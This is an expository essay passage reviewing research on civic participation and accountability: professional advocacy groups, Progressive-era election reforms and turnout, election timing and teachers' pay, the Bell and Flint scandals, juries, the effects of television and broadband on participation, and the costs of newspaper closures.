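Skocpol's figures show professional groups growing as federations shrank, which doesn't prove that one caused the other. Walker, McCarthy and Baumgartner (2011), in *Replacing Members with Managers?*, tested this using the *Encyclopedia of Associations*, a regularly updated directory of American organisations. They sorted 4,832 organisations from its public affairs section, one of 16, by whether they had members.

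Groups with and without members both multiplied, and membership groups made up between 59% and 69% of the total throughout. The share of groups without members was highest in 1968, before the large surge in new advocacy organisations. If staff-run groups had been replacing membership groups, that share should have risen instead.

The researchers then looked at peace, women's and human rights groups between 1965 and 1997, and asked whether more memberless groups in one year led to fewer new membership groups in the next. In simplified form, their model was

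ln(expected new membership groups in year *t*) = *a* + *bN* + *cN*² + other factors,

where *N* is the number of memberless groups in the same field a year earlier. The squared term allows the effect to change as a field gets crowded. The other factors include the number of existing membership groups, congressional hearings, incomes and press coverage. Replacement would make the overall effect of *N* negative.

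Among peace and human rights groups, more memberless groups were followed by more new membership groups. Only women's groups showed a hint of memberless groups replacing membership groups, and it was statistically weak and disappeared after 1977. In all three fields, more membership groups were also followed by more new memberless ones.

Walker and colleagues think staff-run and membership organisations help each other. Staff-run organisations can provide research, legal work and contacts with the press. Some exist mainly to support local participation. The Industrial Areas Foundation, for example, has no members of its own but helps people in poorer areas build community organisations.

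The steady shares are stronger evidence than the regressions, which estimate eight effects from only 33 years of data on two populations that rose and fell almost together. Still, the study makes it hard to argue that professional advocacy groups drove membership groups out of public affairs. If they didn't, closing the advocacy groups wouldn't bring the members back.

But the study counts organisations, not people, so a federation with 800,000 members counts the same as a club with 800. It covers groups devoted to causes, whereas many of the federations whose decline Skocpol regrets were made up of fraternal lodges or veterans' posts. And a group that keeps its "members" but stops holding meetings looks unchanged in the study's count. Skocpol cites a count by Putnam in which the average membership of associations with members fell from 111,000 in 1956 to 13,000 in 1998. Part of that fall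 reflects the arrival of many small groups.

Walker and colleagues accept that the meaning of membership has probably changed. They cite a 1985 survey in which counting people who had only given money raised the number of affiliations from 928 to 2,033. But the share of membership groups in their data with any regional, state or local chapters rose from about 21% in 1974 to over 40% in 1998. This is a problem for Skocpol's argument, although having a few chapters is very different from having 15,000, and newer groups tend to form fewer chapters than older ones did.

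### Who can replace the leaders?

Cause groups are only a small part of organised politics. Schlozman and colleagues, in *Organizations and the Democratic Representation of Interests* (2015), examined more than 33,000 organisations active in national politics in selected years from 1981 to 2011. About 14,000 were active in 2011. Barely a quarter of these were membership associations, and fewer than half of those associations, or at most about one in eight of all active organisations, had individuals as members. Most active organisations had no members of any kind, and nearly two-thirds of those without members were corporations.

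Membership has never guaranteed control over an organisation. Some groups speak mainly for their better-off members, and leaders can ignore the rest. Schlozman and colleagues argue that these problems are even harder to solve when an organisation has no members. When a hospital lobbies Congress, it might be speaking for its patients, its nurses or its trustees, who may want different things. Patients can't vote out the hospital's lobbyist and have no dues to withhold, and most will never learn what the lobbyist asked for. If they switch hospitals, managers at the one they left are unlikely to guess that lobbying was the reason.

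Members of a federation who think their leaders have made a mistake can speak up at a meeting, run against them in an election or leave, and a donor on a mailing list can stop sending money. The children for whom the Children's Defense Fund lobbies can do none of these things. They couldn't have formed a federation either, so without professional advocates they might have had no one to represent them in Washington. But if the Fund misjudges what they need, the people best able to correct it are its staff and the foundations that pay them.

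## What happened when government was made more expert and less open?

American cities began handing civic work to paid specialists half a century before the lodges shrank. Between about 1890 and 1920, reformers gave trained officials more control over city government and rewrote the rules for voting. They were fighting party machines, which gave city jobs and contracts to their supporters and relied on them to win elections. In 1890 centralised machines controlled half of the country's twenty largest cities, according to Anzia's *Partisan Power Play* (2011), a history of how politicians chose the dates of city elections.

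### What the reformers wanted

A political machine could govern a city badly and still win elections. Each party printed its own ballots, listing only its own candidates, so most people voted for the same party for every office. When city and presidential elections fell on the same day, a mayor who neglected the streets could win again because voters liked his party's candidate for president. The New York Times mocked the idea of "Democratic pavements, Republican water-works". Reformers wanted voters to judge city officials on how they ran the city, and wanted honest, competent staff to do the work.

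Most of their main changes had an obvious benefit and an obvious risk.

| Reform | What changed | What reformers hoped for | How it could shut people out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret ballot | One ballot listed every candidate, and people marked it in private | Parties couldn't check the votes they had paid for | People who couldn't read had trouble using it |
| Personal registration | Voters had to sign up in person before the election | Fewer people would vote twice | Offices opened on few days, often in working hours |
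| Off-cycle elections | Cities voted on a different day from the state and the country | Voters would think about the city | Many people didn't make a second trip |
| At-large elections | The whole city elected every councillor, instead of one per district | Less trading of favours between districts | A group that was strong in one district could lose every seat |
| City managers | The council hired a professional to run the city | Honest and efficient administration | Voters couldn't remove the manager directly |

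Some of the reforms worked. New civil service laws made cities hire on merit, which took away much of the parties' power to buy votes with jobs. San Francisco, where a Democratic boss had dominated politics in the 1880s, had no Democratic machine after the 1890s.

New York State moved New York City's elections to odd-numbered years in the 1890s, but the reform clearly didn't do what its supporters had promised. Tammany Hall, the city's political machine, declined for a while but was stronger than ever by 1917. Turnout in city elections fell from 61% in 1897 to 28% of adults in 1925. Both elections took place in odd-numbered years, so the new date can't explain the whole fall. Tammany's share of the vote grew as turnout shrank. City employees still voted, and brought their friends and relatives, because their jobs depended on the result.

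Scholars also disagree about the reformers' motives. Amy Bridges and Jessica Trounstine, both cited by Anzia, argue that the reformers designed their programme to weaken immigrants and the working class, who tended to support the machines. Anzia adds that politicians had already been changing the dates of city elections for their own benefit for decades. In 1860, Philadelphia's Republicans won the city by only a few hundred votes out of 72,000. The next year, Republicans in the state legislature moved the city's elections to the same day as the state's, and every Democrat in the lower house voted against the change. The reformers may have sincerely wanted good government, but they also needed to win elections, and they too changed election dates to help them do it.

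### Why turnout fell after 1896

Presidential turnout fell by 30 percentage points between 1896 and 1924, according to the Census Bureau figures in Infoplease's *Voter Participation in Presidential Elections, 1824–1928*.

| Presidential election | Turnout | Change since 1896, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1896 | 79.3% | – |
| 1900 | 73.2% | −6.1 |
| 1904 | 65.2% | −14.1 |
| 1912 | 58.8% | −20.5 |
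| 1916 | 61.6% | −17.7 |
| 1920 | 49.2% | −30.1 |
| 1924 | 48.9% | −30.4 |
| 1928 | 56.9% | −22.4 |

The drop in 1920 is the easiest to explain. Women had just gained the vote nationwide, and the number of eligible voters doubled, according to the Star Tribune's *1876 election holds record for highest turnout*. Suppose that men kept voting at the 1916 rate of 61.6% and that women made up half of the new electorate. If about 37% of women voted, overall turnout would be 49.2%. The real numbers were messier because women in some states could already vote. Still, extending the vote to women nationwide made the country more open, even though turnout fell.

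Turnout in the South fell from about 60% to about 30% around the turn of the century, as southern states shut Black citizens out of voting. This decline had little to do with government becoming more expert.

The decline in the rest of the country, where turnout fell from 83% to 66% in less than ten years, is harder to explain. The political scientist Walter Dean Burnham started a long argument about its cause with *The Changing Shape of the American Political Universe* (1965). He thought that the election of 1896 had left Republicans in control of most of the North and Democrats in control of the South. In his view, parties stopped working to bring people to the polls because most results were no longer in doubt, and many people stopped voting.

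Two other political scientists, Philip Converse and Jerrold Rusk, gave more weight to the rules. They argued that the old turnout figures included bought votes and repeat votes, and that the secret ballot and registration had removed many of these. Registration also kept out some legitimate voters who couldn't spare the time.

The two explanations have very different implications for self-correction. Bought and repeat votes did nothing to hold officials to account, so a city lost little if turnout fell because those votes disappeared. But if Burnham was right, real citizens stopped voting because their votes no longer threatened anyone in power.

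Pennsylvania allowed a partial test of registration's effect on turnout, because only some of its counties required voters to register. Perez (2014), in *The Effects of Voter Registration and Declining Political Party Competition on Turnout*, describes how Burnham compared 8 counties that required registration with 37 that didn't. Turnout was 14.5% lower where people had to register, but it also fell where they didn't. Burnham concluded that registration explained about a third of the drop. He made the comparison in a 1974 reply to Converse and Rusk, where he also argued that nobody had shown that corruption was universal in the countryside.

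Cox and Kousser's *Turnout and Rural Corruption* (1981) looked for that corruption in New York, using election returns and newspaper stories from the time. The returns gave some support to both theories, but neither fit the detailed evidence well.

Perez then gathered the registration laws of 27 states outside the South from 1880 to 1916, and compared each state with itself over time. Registration explained only about one point of the 17-point fall, and registration and weaker competition together explained two or three. Registration had a larger effect in states with more immigrants. An earlier study of 15 states had attributed a much larger share, about 40%, to changes in the rules. If Perez is right, about 14 points remain unexplained.

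Some of the lost votes were probably fraudulent, but the fall was so large and widespread that many real voters must also have stopped voting. The reforms of the period made voting harder and probably kept some people away, but the evidence doesn't show that they caused most of the decline.

### Who gains when few people vote?

Election dates allow a better test of the reforms, because about 80% of American cities still vote off-cycle, on different dates from national elections. Anzia argues that voting for the school board takes only a few more seconds for someone already voting for president. If the school board has its own election in the spring, most people stay at home, and those who vote tend to have something at stake. She adds that an organised group can remind its supporters of the date and drive them to the polls, and that each extra vote counts for more when turnout is low.

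A Michigan school board member quoted by Anzia said that if 3,000 people vote in June, teachers can get 1,600 voters to the polls and have a majority, but if 16,000 people vote in November, the same 1,600 are only 10% of the total.

Anzia (2011), in *Election Timing and the Electoral Influence of Interest Groups*, tested this on teachers' pay, because teachers' unions are usually the strongest group in school board elections and nearly all of them want higher salaries. The study covered 672 school districts in eight states where some districts voted off-cycle and others didn't. In simplified form, the model was

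ln(salary) = *a* + *b* × off-cycle + other factors,

where "off-cycle" is 1 for districts that voted on their own date and 0 for the rest. The other factors included the district's size, income and racial make-up, and which state it was in. Since the model uses the logarithm of salary, a *b* of 0.037 means that pay was about 3.8% higher.

In California, teachers with a master's degree and ten years' experience earned $2,072 more a year in districts with off-cycle elections. New teachers earned only 1.5% more in off-cycle districts, while those at the top of the scale earned 4.2% more. This pattern fits the theory, because unions tend to focus most on their senior members.

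In Minnesota, where typical turnout was 23 points lower in off-cycle school elections, Anzia found that teachers earned about 2% more in off-cycle districts. Superintendents, who run the districts and don't usually belong to unions, earned no more than elsewhere. If teachers earned more simply because off-cycle voters were richer and happier to spend money on schools, superintendents would probably have earned more too.

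The effect also depended on how many people were already voting. A fall in turnout from 10% to 5% of registered voters was associated with a 0.7% rise in average teachers' pay, while a fall from 30% to 25% was associated with a rise of only 0.3%. Above 28%, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Losing voters seems to matter most when few are left, as does losing people who might spot a fault in the water.

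This evidence has problems. Strong unions may win both higher pay and the election dates they prefer, and Anzia admits her measure of union strength was crude. Laws that force districts to change their dates provide a cleaner test. When Texas passed such a law, the districts that moved to national dates gave teachers raises about 1% smaller. Research on California found an effect of less than 1%, and that result depended on the method.

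The newest and broadest study found weaker evidence that election timing affects policy. De Benedictis-Kessner and Warshaw (2026), in *The Electoral and Policy Effects of Election Timing*, used elections from 1990 to 2022 in 661 cities and 578 counties, and followed places that changed their election dates. Moving a mayoral election to the date of a national election raised turnout by about 18% of the population, more than doubling it. In California, it also cut the share of voters aged over 65 by about 15 percentage points. Yet total spending, the number of public employees and their average pay didn't change significantly.

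School boards may be different because they deal with one dominant group, while cities deal with many groups that want different things. An average can also hide gains for a particular group. Anzia's dissertation, *Election timing and the political influence of the organized*, found that firefighters were better paid in California cities with off-cycle elections. Together, these studies suggest low turnout helps organised groups a little in some places and has no visible effect on most city budgets.

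Higher pay for teachers isn't necessarily a mistake, either, since it may attract better ones. Teachers' salaries are also only an indirect measure of whether officials have to worry about everyone else, which is what matters for self-correction. Hajnal, Hartney and colleagues' *Election Dates and Voter Knowledge* provides more direct evidence from California. When school board elections there were held on the same day as national elections, the results depended more on how well the schools were doing.

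Hajnal and colleagues also tested the reformers' best argument, that people who turn out for a separate local election know more about local affairs. They compared voters in three surveys on city government, suburban politics and schools, and found little sign that those who voted in separate local elections were better informed. The surveys can't settle the matter, because they didn't question the same people before and after a change of election date. But several states have since moved local elections back to national dates, and there is little evidence so far that this leaves local elections to be decided by uninformed voters.

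### Bell: a vote that few people noticed

Bell, a small city in Los Angeles County, is an extreme case of what can happen when hardly anyone votes. In 2005, after a scandal over high salaries in nearby South Gate, California limited the pay of council members in most cities. The limit didn't apply to cities with their own charter, a kind of local constitution, so Bell's officials called a special election to adopt one.

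Officials told voters that the charter would give them more local control. The election material didn't mention that it would also let council members avoid the new pay limit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Recall effort could halt city operations in scandal-plagued Bell* (2010). Fewer than 400 people voted, and 336 of them voted yes, according to an editorial in the paper.

About 300 more "no" votes would have defeated the charter. But higher turnout alone might not have changed the result, because the extra voters would have read the same election material and had no reason to object. Turnout was low and voters also lacked information, so it is hard to say how much each problem mattered.

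Pay for the part-time council then rose from $61,992 a year to at least $96,996, according to *Bell council used little-noticed ballot measure to skirt state salary limits*, another Los Angeles Times report. LAist, a local news site, explained that on paper members received only $150 a month for sitting on the council, and that the rest came from seats on various boards, which met rarely and sometimes for only one minute.

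The appointed officials received even more. Robert Rizzo, the city's chief administrator, stood to receive a pension of about $600,000 a year. The city manager of Manhattan Beach, a much richer town nearby, had a salary of $257,484. According to the paper's timeline of the scandal, a judge later found that Rizzo and his deputy had a plan to hide city salaries, which included keeping the police chief's contract secret.

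So the first step of self-correction failed for about five years. Residents couldn't detect high salaries directly, the way they can taste bad water. Many people in Bell weren't citizens and couldn't vote, and those in the country illegally had good reason to avoid attention. Officials elsewhere weren't much of a safeguard. When the story broke, a county prosecutor said the administrators' pay didn't appear to violate any law, since state law limited what council members earned but not what they paid their staff. His office was investigating the council's own pay, though.

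It took Los Angeles Times reporters to discover the salaries, which the paper exposed in July 2010. Rizzo, his deputy and the police chief agreed to leave that month after an emergency council meeting. By August, residents were organising a recall, a special vote to remove elected officials before their terms end, even though removing most of the council at once threatened to halt city business. Voters chose an entirely new council in March 2011, about eight months after the salaries were exposed. *Bell voters cast out the old and opt for the new* describes people queuing into the evening to vote.

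### Flint: complaints without a vote

Flint's residents noticed that something was wrong with their water and repeatedly told officials, but they couldn't vote out the people in charge.

Michigan's emergency manager law let the state appoint a manager to run a city in financial trouble, with the powers of its elected mayor and council. The argument for this was reasonable, since a city that can't pay its bills may need someone who can make unpopular cuts without worrying about the next election. But it also meant that residents couldn't vote the manager out if the cuts went wrong.

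The governor's own task force interviewed 63 people and found that emergency managers, not elected officials, had decided to use the Flint River as the city's main water source, MIRS News Service reported in *Flint task force slams EM law, all levels of government* (2016). Ken Sikkema, a former state Senate majority leader who co-led the task force, told Michigan Public that an emergency manager had "virtually dictatorial control".

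The experts at Michigan's environmental regulator failed too. They were supposed to check that the water was safe, and the task force accused the regulator of "intransigence and belligerence". When the task force released its report, Kolb said that the regulator's officials never backed off their decisions "no matter how many red flags they saw", as Michigan Public reported. The complaints reached people with the power and training to investigate, but they had already decided that the water was fine and argued with evidence that it wasn't.

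Residents' complaints achieved very little in the sixteen months between the switch to the river in April 2014 and Marc Edwards's report of high lead levels. Once people whom officials couldn't dismiss as easily had produced measurements, the state reversed course in about six weeks.

An elected council might also have chosen the river, and the regulator would have given it the same bad advice. The task force still thought the emergency manager law had made things worse. According to Egan and Dolan's *Task Force Slams Flint Crisis, Demands Review Of Emergency Manager Law* (2016), it found that the law had removed checks and balances, and it urged the governor to look for alternatives that kept local elected officials involved.

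Bell kept its elections, which weren't enough to prevent abuse but let residents remove the whole council within months once they knew about it. Flint's residents had to persuade state officials to admit a mistake. Two scandals can't show that expert-run cities make more mistakes than others, because well-run cities don't make the news. But they do show that correction can fail either because residents don't know about a problem or because they can't remove the officials responsible, and that fixing one may not fix the other.

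### Fewer jurors

Officials and lawyers have also taken over much of the work that juries once did. A jury gives ordinary people power over the state, because the prosecutor must convince them to get a conviction. But most criminal cases in the United States now end in a plea bargain, in which the defendant admits guilt in return for a lighter charge or sentence, and no jury hears the evidence. The Jury and Democracy Project, a research group that studies how jury service affects people, notes that legal reforms have reduced the use of criminal juries, and that policymakers never carefully considered the harm to civic life.

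Plea bargains are quicker and cheaper than trials, spare witnesses from testifying, and let both sides know what they are getting. But they also move the decision from a dozen members of the public to a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, who usually negotiate in private. As a result, fewer outsiders get the chance to notice bad habits among police or prosecutors, such as relying on weak evidence.

Jury service may also make people more likely to vote. Such an effect is hard to test for most civic activities, since people who join a committee were probably already more interested in politics. But courts summon jurors, who have little control over whether their trial reaches a verdict.

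*Civic Awakening in the Jury Room* (Gastil, Deess and Weiser, 2002) examined whether people who had served on juries in Thurston County, Washington, voted in later elections. Jurors who reached a verdict were more likely to vote afterwards than jurors who couldn't agree or whose trial ended before deliberations began. This difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often each person had voted before and for other features of the trial.

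Evidence from one county is limited support for a general claim, so Gastil and his colleagues then studied court and voting records from around the country. Their *Jury Service and Electoral Participation* (2008) again linked deliberating on a jury with later voting. They also interviewed 12 recent jurors and found that people could see voting and jury service as related duties.

The effect doesn't seem to extend to every kind of jury. *Deliberative Democracy and the American Civil Jury* (Hans, Gastil and Feller, 2014) cites a 2010 study of jury service and voting records in seven states. The study found that people became more engaged after serving on criminal juries, but found no overall increase among those who served on civil juries, which decide disputes such as injury or contract lawsuits. Plea bargaining replaces criminal trials, so it removes the kind of jury service for which there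 is evidence of a benefit.

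## What did television and the internet do to participation?

City reformers changed the rules of voting, and plea bargaining took cases away from juries. Television gave people something else to do in the evening, without changing any rules. This is displacement, in which a new activity or medium takes the time, attention or money that an older one used. Putnam blamed television for part of the decline in American civic participation, though people who were already lonely may have watched more of it.

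Researchers can better estimate a technology's effect on participation when it reaches some places years before others. Suppose two similar towns both have 50% turnout. Turnout falls to 46% in the town that gets television, while it falls to 49% in the town that doesn't have a station yet. National events affected both towns, so the extra three-point drop is an estimate of television's effect. The estimate is only good if turnout in the two towns would otherwise have changed in the same way. This method doesn't work for a technology that reaches nearly everyone at once, as AI chatbots did. That is one reason studies of AI use rely more on experiments.

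### A freeze on new stations

Television reached different parts of the United States at different times, partly by accident. Commercial broadcasting began in July 1941, but the government soon banned new stations to save materials for the war. The federal regulator issued more than 100 licences between 1946 and 1948, then realised that stations in neighbouring areas were interfering with one another and issued no more until April 1952.

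In *Television and Voter Turnout* (2006), Gentzkow used these delays to compare turnout in about 3,000 counties. Large, rich cities tended to get television first, and their turnout might have been falling anyway. But signals travelled roughly 100 miles, so rural counties near big cities also got television early. One was Newton County, Indiana, near Chicago, which had 27 people per square mile and no urban population. Gentzkow could therefore compare places like Newton with similar rural counties farther from a big city. In all 18 comparisons among similar counties, television was associated with lower turnout, and the effect was statistically significant in 17.

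In simplified form, the model was

turnout = county's usual level + regional trend + *b* × years of television + other factors.

Gentzkow estimated that each year of television lowered a county's turnout in midterm elections by about 0.2 percentage points, or roughly two points per decade. For presidential elections, the estimated drop was about 0.07 points per year, which could be chance. He then estimated how much higher turnout outside the South would have been without television.

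| | Midterm elections | Presidential elections |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in turnout, 1950s to 1980s–90s | 11 points | 13 points |
| Television's share of the fall, main estimate | 5.6 points | 3.1 points |
| Range across three versions of the model | 4.1 to 9.5 points | 1.3 to 6.2 points |

Television therefore explains about half of the midterm decline and perhaps a quarter of the presidential one. Gentzkow urges great caution about these estimates, because the data don't clearly show whether the effect faded as people got used to television. Most of the decline happened before 1970, so McDonald and Popkin's correction doesn't remove it.

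### Less news about the local race

Early television carried very little news. Until 1963, the national bulletins on NBC and CBS lasted 15 minutes, and the full text of one would have filled three columns of a newspaper's front page. Local stations usually offered half an hour, but 20 minutes of that was sport and weather. Meanwhile, people used other sources less. The average household's radio listening fell from four hours a day in 1950 to just over two in 1955.

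A survey from the 1952 election gives a rough idea of what people missed. Compared with similar people elsewhere, those in counties with television were about 11 percentage points less likely to have read about the campaign in a newspaper and 28 points less likely to have heard about it on the radio. Among people who planned to vote, those in television counties were 25 points less likely to be able to name a House candidate. That gap is surprisingly large, since only 26% of the whole sample could name one. The survey also covers only one point in time, so it is weaker evidence than the turnout figures.

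Television reduced turnout more in midterm elections than in presidential ones, and it covered midterms less. This suggests that turnout fell partly because people lost political information. If television had only kept people at home, it should have reduced turnout about equally in both kinds of election, because voting takes about as long in each. Midterm turnout also fell more where one television market contained many congressional districts, which left stations less time to cover each race. The number of districts made no clear difference in presidential years.

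Television probably reduced local news even for people who never bought a set. Newspapers sold their own local reporting and national stories from wire services as one product. When people could watch national news at home for free, some readers and advertisers left, and papers had less reason to pay for reporting of any kind. Angelucci, Cagé and Sinkinson (2020) examined old issues of 102 American newspapers in *Media Competition and News Diets*. After television arrived, circulation fell by 3.1% across the country's daily papers, and the sampled papers printed 10.1% fewer original local stories. The number of national wire stories barely changed.

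Voters also became more likely to choose the same party for president and Congress. City reformers had tried to end this kind of party-line voting half a century earlier.

Television replaced some of newspapers' role in getting people to vote, but only in presidential elections. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson (2011) found in *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics* that one additional newspaper raised turnout by about 0.3 percentage points, mainly when it was the first in its area. After radio and television arrived, newspapers had less effect on presidential turnout but about the same effect as before on congressional turnout.

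### Norway and Canada

In Norway, by contrast, Sorensen (2016) found in *The Impact of State Television on Voter Turnout* that television slightly raised turnout. Television spread there during the 1960s and 1970s, and geography largely determined which places got a signal first. The study also found that the public broadcaster quickly became a major source of political information and that people became more interested in politics.

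Canada's early television stations offer a way to separate the effect of television itself from the effect of its programmes. Until 1958, the government allowed only one station in each area, either public or private, so viewers could not choose between them. Private stations had to carry some of the public broadcaster's national programmes. They also imported popular American shows, and offset the cost with local news, which was cheap to produce. *From Couch to Poll* (Bühler and Dickens, 2024) reports that in prime time, private stations showed about 40 minutes of locally made news and information for every hour of national news and information, compared with 18 minutes on public stations. Both kinds of station carried similar amounts of entertainment, and newspaper circulation fell at similar rates in the areas they served.

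Turnout fell only in districts with public television. *National Content, Local Consequences* (2026), a summary of the published study, puts the fall at 2.1 percentage points compared with districts that had no television. Members of Parliament from districts with private stations talked more about the places they represented and voted against their own party more often. This dissent suggests that they had more to fear from their constituents, though dissent isn't always good for voters.

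The public broadcaster opened its first stations in Montreal and Toronto, so districts didn't get television at random. To account for this, Bühler and Dickens simulated 500 other orders in which the transmitters could have opened, then checked whether turnout changed in districts whose signal was stronger or weaker than the simulations predicted. This makes it less likely that television merely reached districts where turnout was about to fall.

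In both the American and Canadian studies, turnout fell when people switched from sources that covered their own district to one that mostly didn't. But Norway's state television was also a national service, and it didn't reduce turnout. The effect of national programming probably depends on what people knew before and what they are voting on. Norwegians choose between party lists, so national news about the parties may help them decide, while Canadians and Americans elect one person to represent their district. None of the three studies tests that explanation.

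Local information matters even more for city government, which national news rarely covers. A Norwegian-style bulletin might have told the residents of Bell a lot about Congress without mentioning their city manager's salary. *Does Democracy Die in Darkness?* found that healthier local newspapers were associated with higher turnout in mayoral elections across 233 Canadian municipalities. This is only a correlation, and towns with keen voters may buy more newspapers.

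### Fewer meetings, but no worse roads

Television might affect groups more than voting, because groups need people's evenings all year round, while voting takes an hour or so every few years. In *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?*, Olken (2009) studied about 600 villages in East and Central Java, Indonesia, where mountains block signals from the cities, so neighbouring areas can receive different numbers of channels. People spent about 14 more minutes a day on television and radio for each extra channel they could receive. Olken couldn't separate the effects of television and radio, because places with good reception for one tended to have good reception for the other.

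The average village Olken studied had 179 community groups, or one for every 15 adults. Each extra television channel was associated with about 7% fewer groups. Neighbourhood associations, school committees and shared maintenance work were among the hardest hit, while religious groups were less affected. The share of people who said that others can generally be trusted averaged 25%, and was about 4 percentage points lower with each extra channel. People did not visit one another more to make up for the missing meetings. Olken also followed places across Indonesia as private channels spread after 1993, and again found that participation fell where more channels arrived.

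All the villages in Java were building roads at the time, with money from a national programme. Residents planned the work at one open meeting, and the builders had to explain their spending at three more. Olken's staff attended all four. Engineers later dug samples out of the finished roads, checked local prices and asked what the workers had earned. Olken measured the missing money as

ln(cost the village reported) − ln(cost the engineers estimated).

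The average was 0.24, which means that a typical village reported spending about 27% more than its road seems to have cost.

About 3% fewer people came to these meetings for each extra channel. But about as many people spoke, they raised about as many problems, and they were just as likely to vote for serious action. Nor did more money go missing in villages with more channels. If anything, slightly less did, though the statistical strength of that result depended on which villages Olken included. In an experiment in the same setting, Olken had extra invitations to the meetings sent out, and this made no clear difference to how much money went missing.

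This is good evidence that participation can fall without making government measurably worse. But an extra channel reduced attendance at a typical meeting only slightly, from about 43 people to 42. If each person independently has a 1% chance of spotting a fault, that lowers the chance that anyone spots it from 35% to 34%. A study of a few hundred roads couldn't detect a change that small.

Corruption also rarely came up at the meetings to begin with. Villagers discussed a problem related to corruption at only 6% of the meetings about spending, and they voted for serious action, such as replacing a supplier or requesting an outside audit, at about 2%. Since the meetings almost never led anyone to return the money, a small drop in attendance could leave them about as effective as before. Lower attendance might have mattered more in villages where residents regularly caught thieves.

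Other people were watching the builders too. Olken's staff sat in the room taking notes, and some areas also had outside audits. A builder who expects an inspection may steal the same amount however many neighbours turn up.

A road is also a short project with a budget and scheduled meetings, so the study can't show whether villages with fewer groups would struggle with a problem that nobody had called a meeting about, such as a contaminated well. Olken couldn't test the effect on voting either, because 99% of people said they had voted. There may also have been harms outside government. Each extra channel was associated with about 14% fewer groups that ran shared savings schemes, a common way to save in poorer countries.

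### What broadband displaced in Britain

The internet offers far more entertainment than a few television channels, but it also gives people new ways to take part in civic life. In Britain, its early effects depended on where engineers had put telephone exchanges in the 1930s. They designed the network for voice calls, which worked equally well over long and short copper wires. But a broadband signal weakens along the wire, and the first two kilometres can halve its speed, so seventy years later a family's distance from the exchange affected how fast their internet was.

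*Broadband Internet and social capital* (Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues, 2022) used surveys that had followed nearly 20,000 people, some since the early 1990s. Before 2005, when few homes had broadband, people near a telephone exchange showed no unusual change in participation. After that, they became less likely to take part in organisations than people farther away.

| Activity | Change in the likelihood of taking part, for people living 1.8 km closer to the exchange |
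|---|---|
| Any of the six kinds of organisation below | −5% |
| Political parties | −19% |
| Voluntary service groups | −10% |
| Trade unions | −4% (weak evidence) |
| Professional associations, environmental groups, scouts and guides | No clear change |
| Meeting friends, talking to neighbours, going to the cinema | No clear change by 2008 |

Some of these relative changes are small in absolute terms. Fewer than 3% of people took part in a political party, so a 19% fall is about half a percentage point. Still, Geraci and colleagues estimate that faster connections affected the participation of about 450,000 people.

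People seem to have kept up the activities that benefited them directly. They still saw their friends and stayed in professional associations, which help with their careers. Unions, which bargain for their own members, also lost little. Parties and voluntary groups mostly produce benefits for everyone, including those who stay at home, so they are easier to give up when there is something more entertaining to do. That is bad for self-correction, which often depends on a few people doing tedious work that benefits a whole town.

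East Germany had a similar accident of engineering, because some areas had fibre cables that didn't work with the usual kind of broadband. Researchers there found no clear effect on volunteering or political engagement. Geraci and colleagues suggest that Germans already had stronger civic habits, and that they used the internet more than the British did for public affairs and keeping in touch, and less for shopping and games. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from comparing two countries that differ in many other ways. Other studies have found that fast internet reduced voter turnout in both countries.

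### New movements in Italy

An early decline in participation can be temporary, as it was in Italy. Geraci and colleagues recount that the economists Filippo Campante, Ruben Durante and Francesco Sobbrio found that broadband at first reduced political participation there. Later, as people began using social media, it brought new interest in public affairs, and the early fall in turnout reversed. New movements had learned to organise online without established parties. The best known was the Five Star Movement, which grew out of a comedian's blog and won about a quarter of the vote in the 2013 general election.

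Online networks can also help people challenge officials between elections. In Russia, the spread of VK, a social network similar to Facebook, increased protests against fraud in the 2011 parliamentary elections by making them easier to organise, but it also increased overall support for the government.

Geraci and colleagues found no such recovery in the British organisations they studied. A faster connection reduced party participation by about 18% in 2005–08 and 23% in 2010–17, even though far more people were using social media by then. The difference between the two periods could be chance. However, the surveys asked about established kinds of organisation, so someone who ran a local campaign from a Facebook group could have answered no to every question.

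## Did institutions correct themselves less well when fewer people watched?

Olken found no sign that builders stole more in Indonesian villages where fewer people came to meetings about the road. Research on American newspapers has found more harm. When a paper closes, a town loses reporters whose job was to read its budget and attend its council meetings. Several groups of researchers have measured how borrowing costs, company misconduct and corruption cases changed afterward.

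### What a closed newspaper costs a county

American cities, counties and school districts borrow money by selling municipal bonds. Lenders charge more if they think a government may waste the money or fail to repay it, so the interest rate is a rough measure of how far they trust it. *Financing dies in darkness?* (Gao, Lee and Murphy, 2020) studied 204 newspaper closures between 1996 and 2015, using interest rates from three years after each one. The changes were small, so they are given in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point. A rate of 4.10% is ten basis points higher than a rate of 4.00%.

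The average bond issue was about $65 million, with money outstanding for about ten years. Ten extra basis points on an issue of that size cost

$65,000,000 × 0.001 × 10 years = $650,000.

That figure is the best known from the research, but it is near the top of the range. The average increase for all new bonds was 5.5 basis points, or about $360,000 by the same calculation. The increase was 10.6 points for revenue bonds, which governments repay from a particular project's income and whose money is easier to misuse. Even ten basis points would add only 2.5% to the interest bill on a 4% loan.

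Newspapers may close because a place is getting poorer, and lenders would charge that place more even if its newspaper stayed open. Gao and colleagues made several comparisons to account for this.

| Where a newspaper closed | Rise in the cost of new bonds, in basis points |
|---|---|
| Compared with a neighbouring county of similar size that had its own paper | 7.3 |
| In counties with few papers to begin with | 10.3 |
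| In counties with many papers | No clear change |
| After Craigslist arrived and made closure more likely | 4 to 6 |
| In states whose capital is far from the main centre of business | 12.3 |
| In states whose capital is close to it | 5.5 |

Craigslist is a website for classified advertisements, which used to bring newspapers much of their income. Like television, it reached different places in different years, and its arrival raised the chance of a newspaper closing by about ten percentage points. Apart from closing newspapers, Craigslist had no obvious effect on a county's credit. If it had no other effect on credit, the closures it caused show the effect of losing a newspaper rather than of a failing local economy.

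Losing a newspaper did clear damage only in places that had few newspapers to begin with, a pattern similar to the one in the earlier calculation about residents spotting a fault.

Lenders may charge a higher interest rate after a newspaper closes because they know less, even if the government hasn't got worse. Gao and colleagues found some evidence of this: after a closure, the prices at which people traded local bonds became about 5% more spread out, which suggests buyers were less sure what the bonds were worth. But the governments also changed. They employed about four more people per 1,000 residents, collected about $85 more tax per resident and ran a deficit about $53 larger per resident. They also sold more of their bonds through negotiated deals instead of competitive bidding. The extra employees may have been nurses whom residents wanted, but the negotiated deals are harder to justify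 because they usually cost more.

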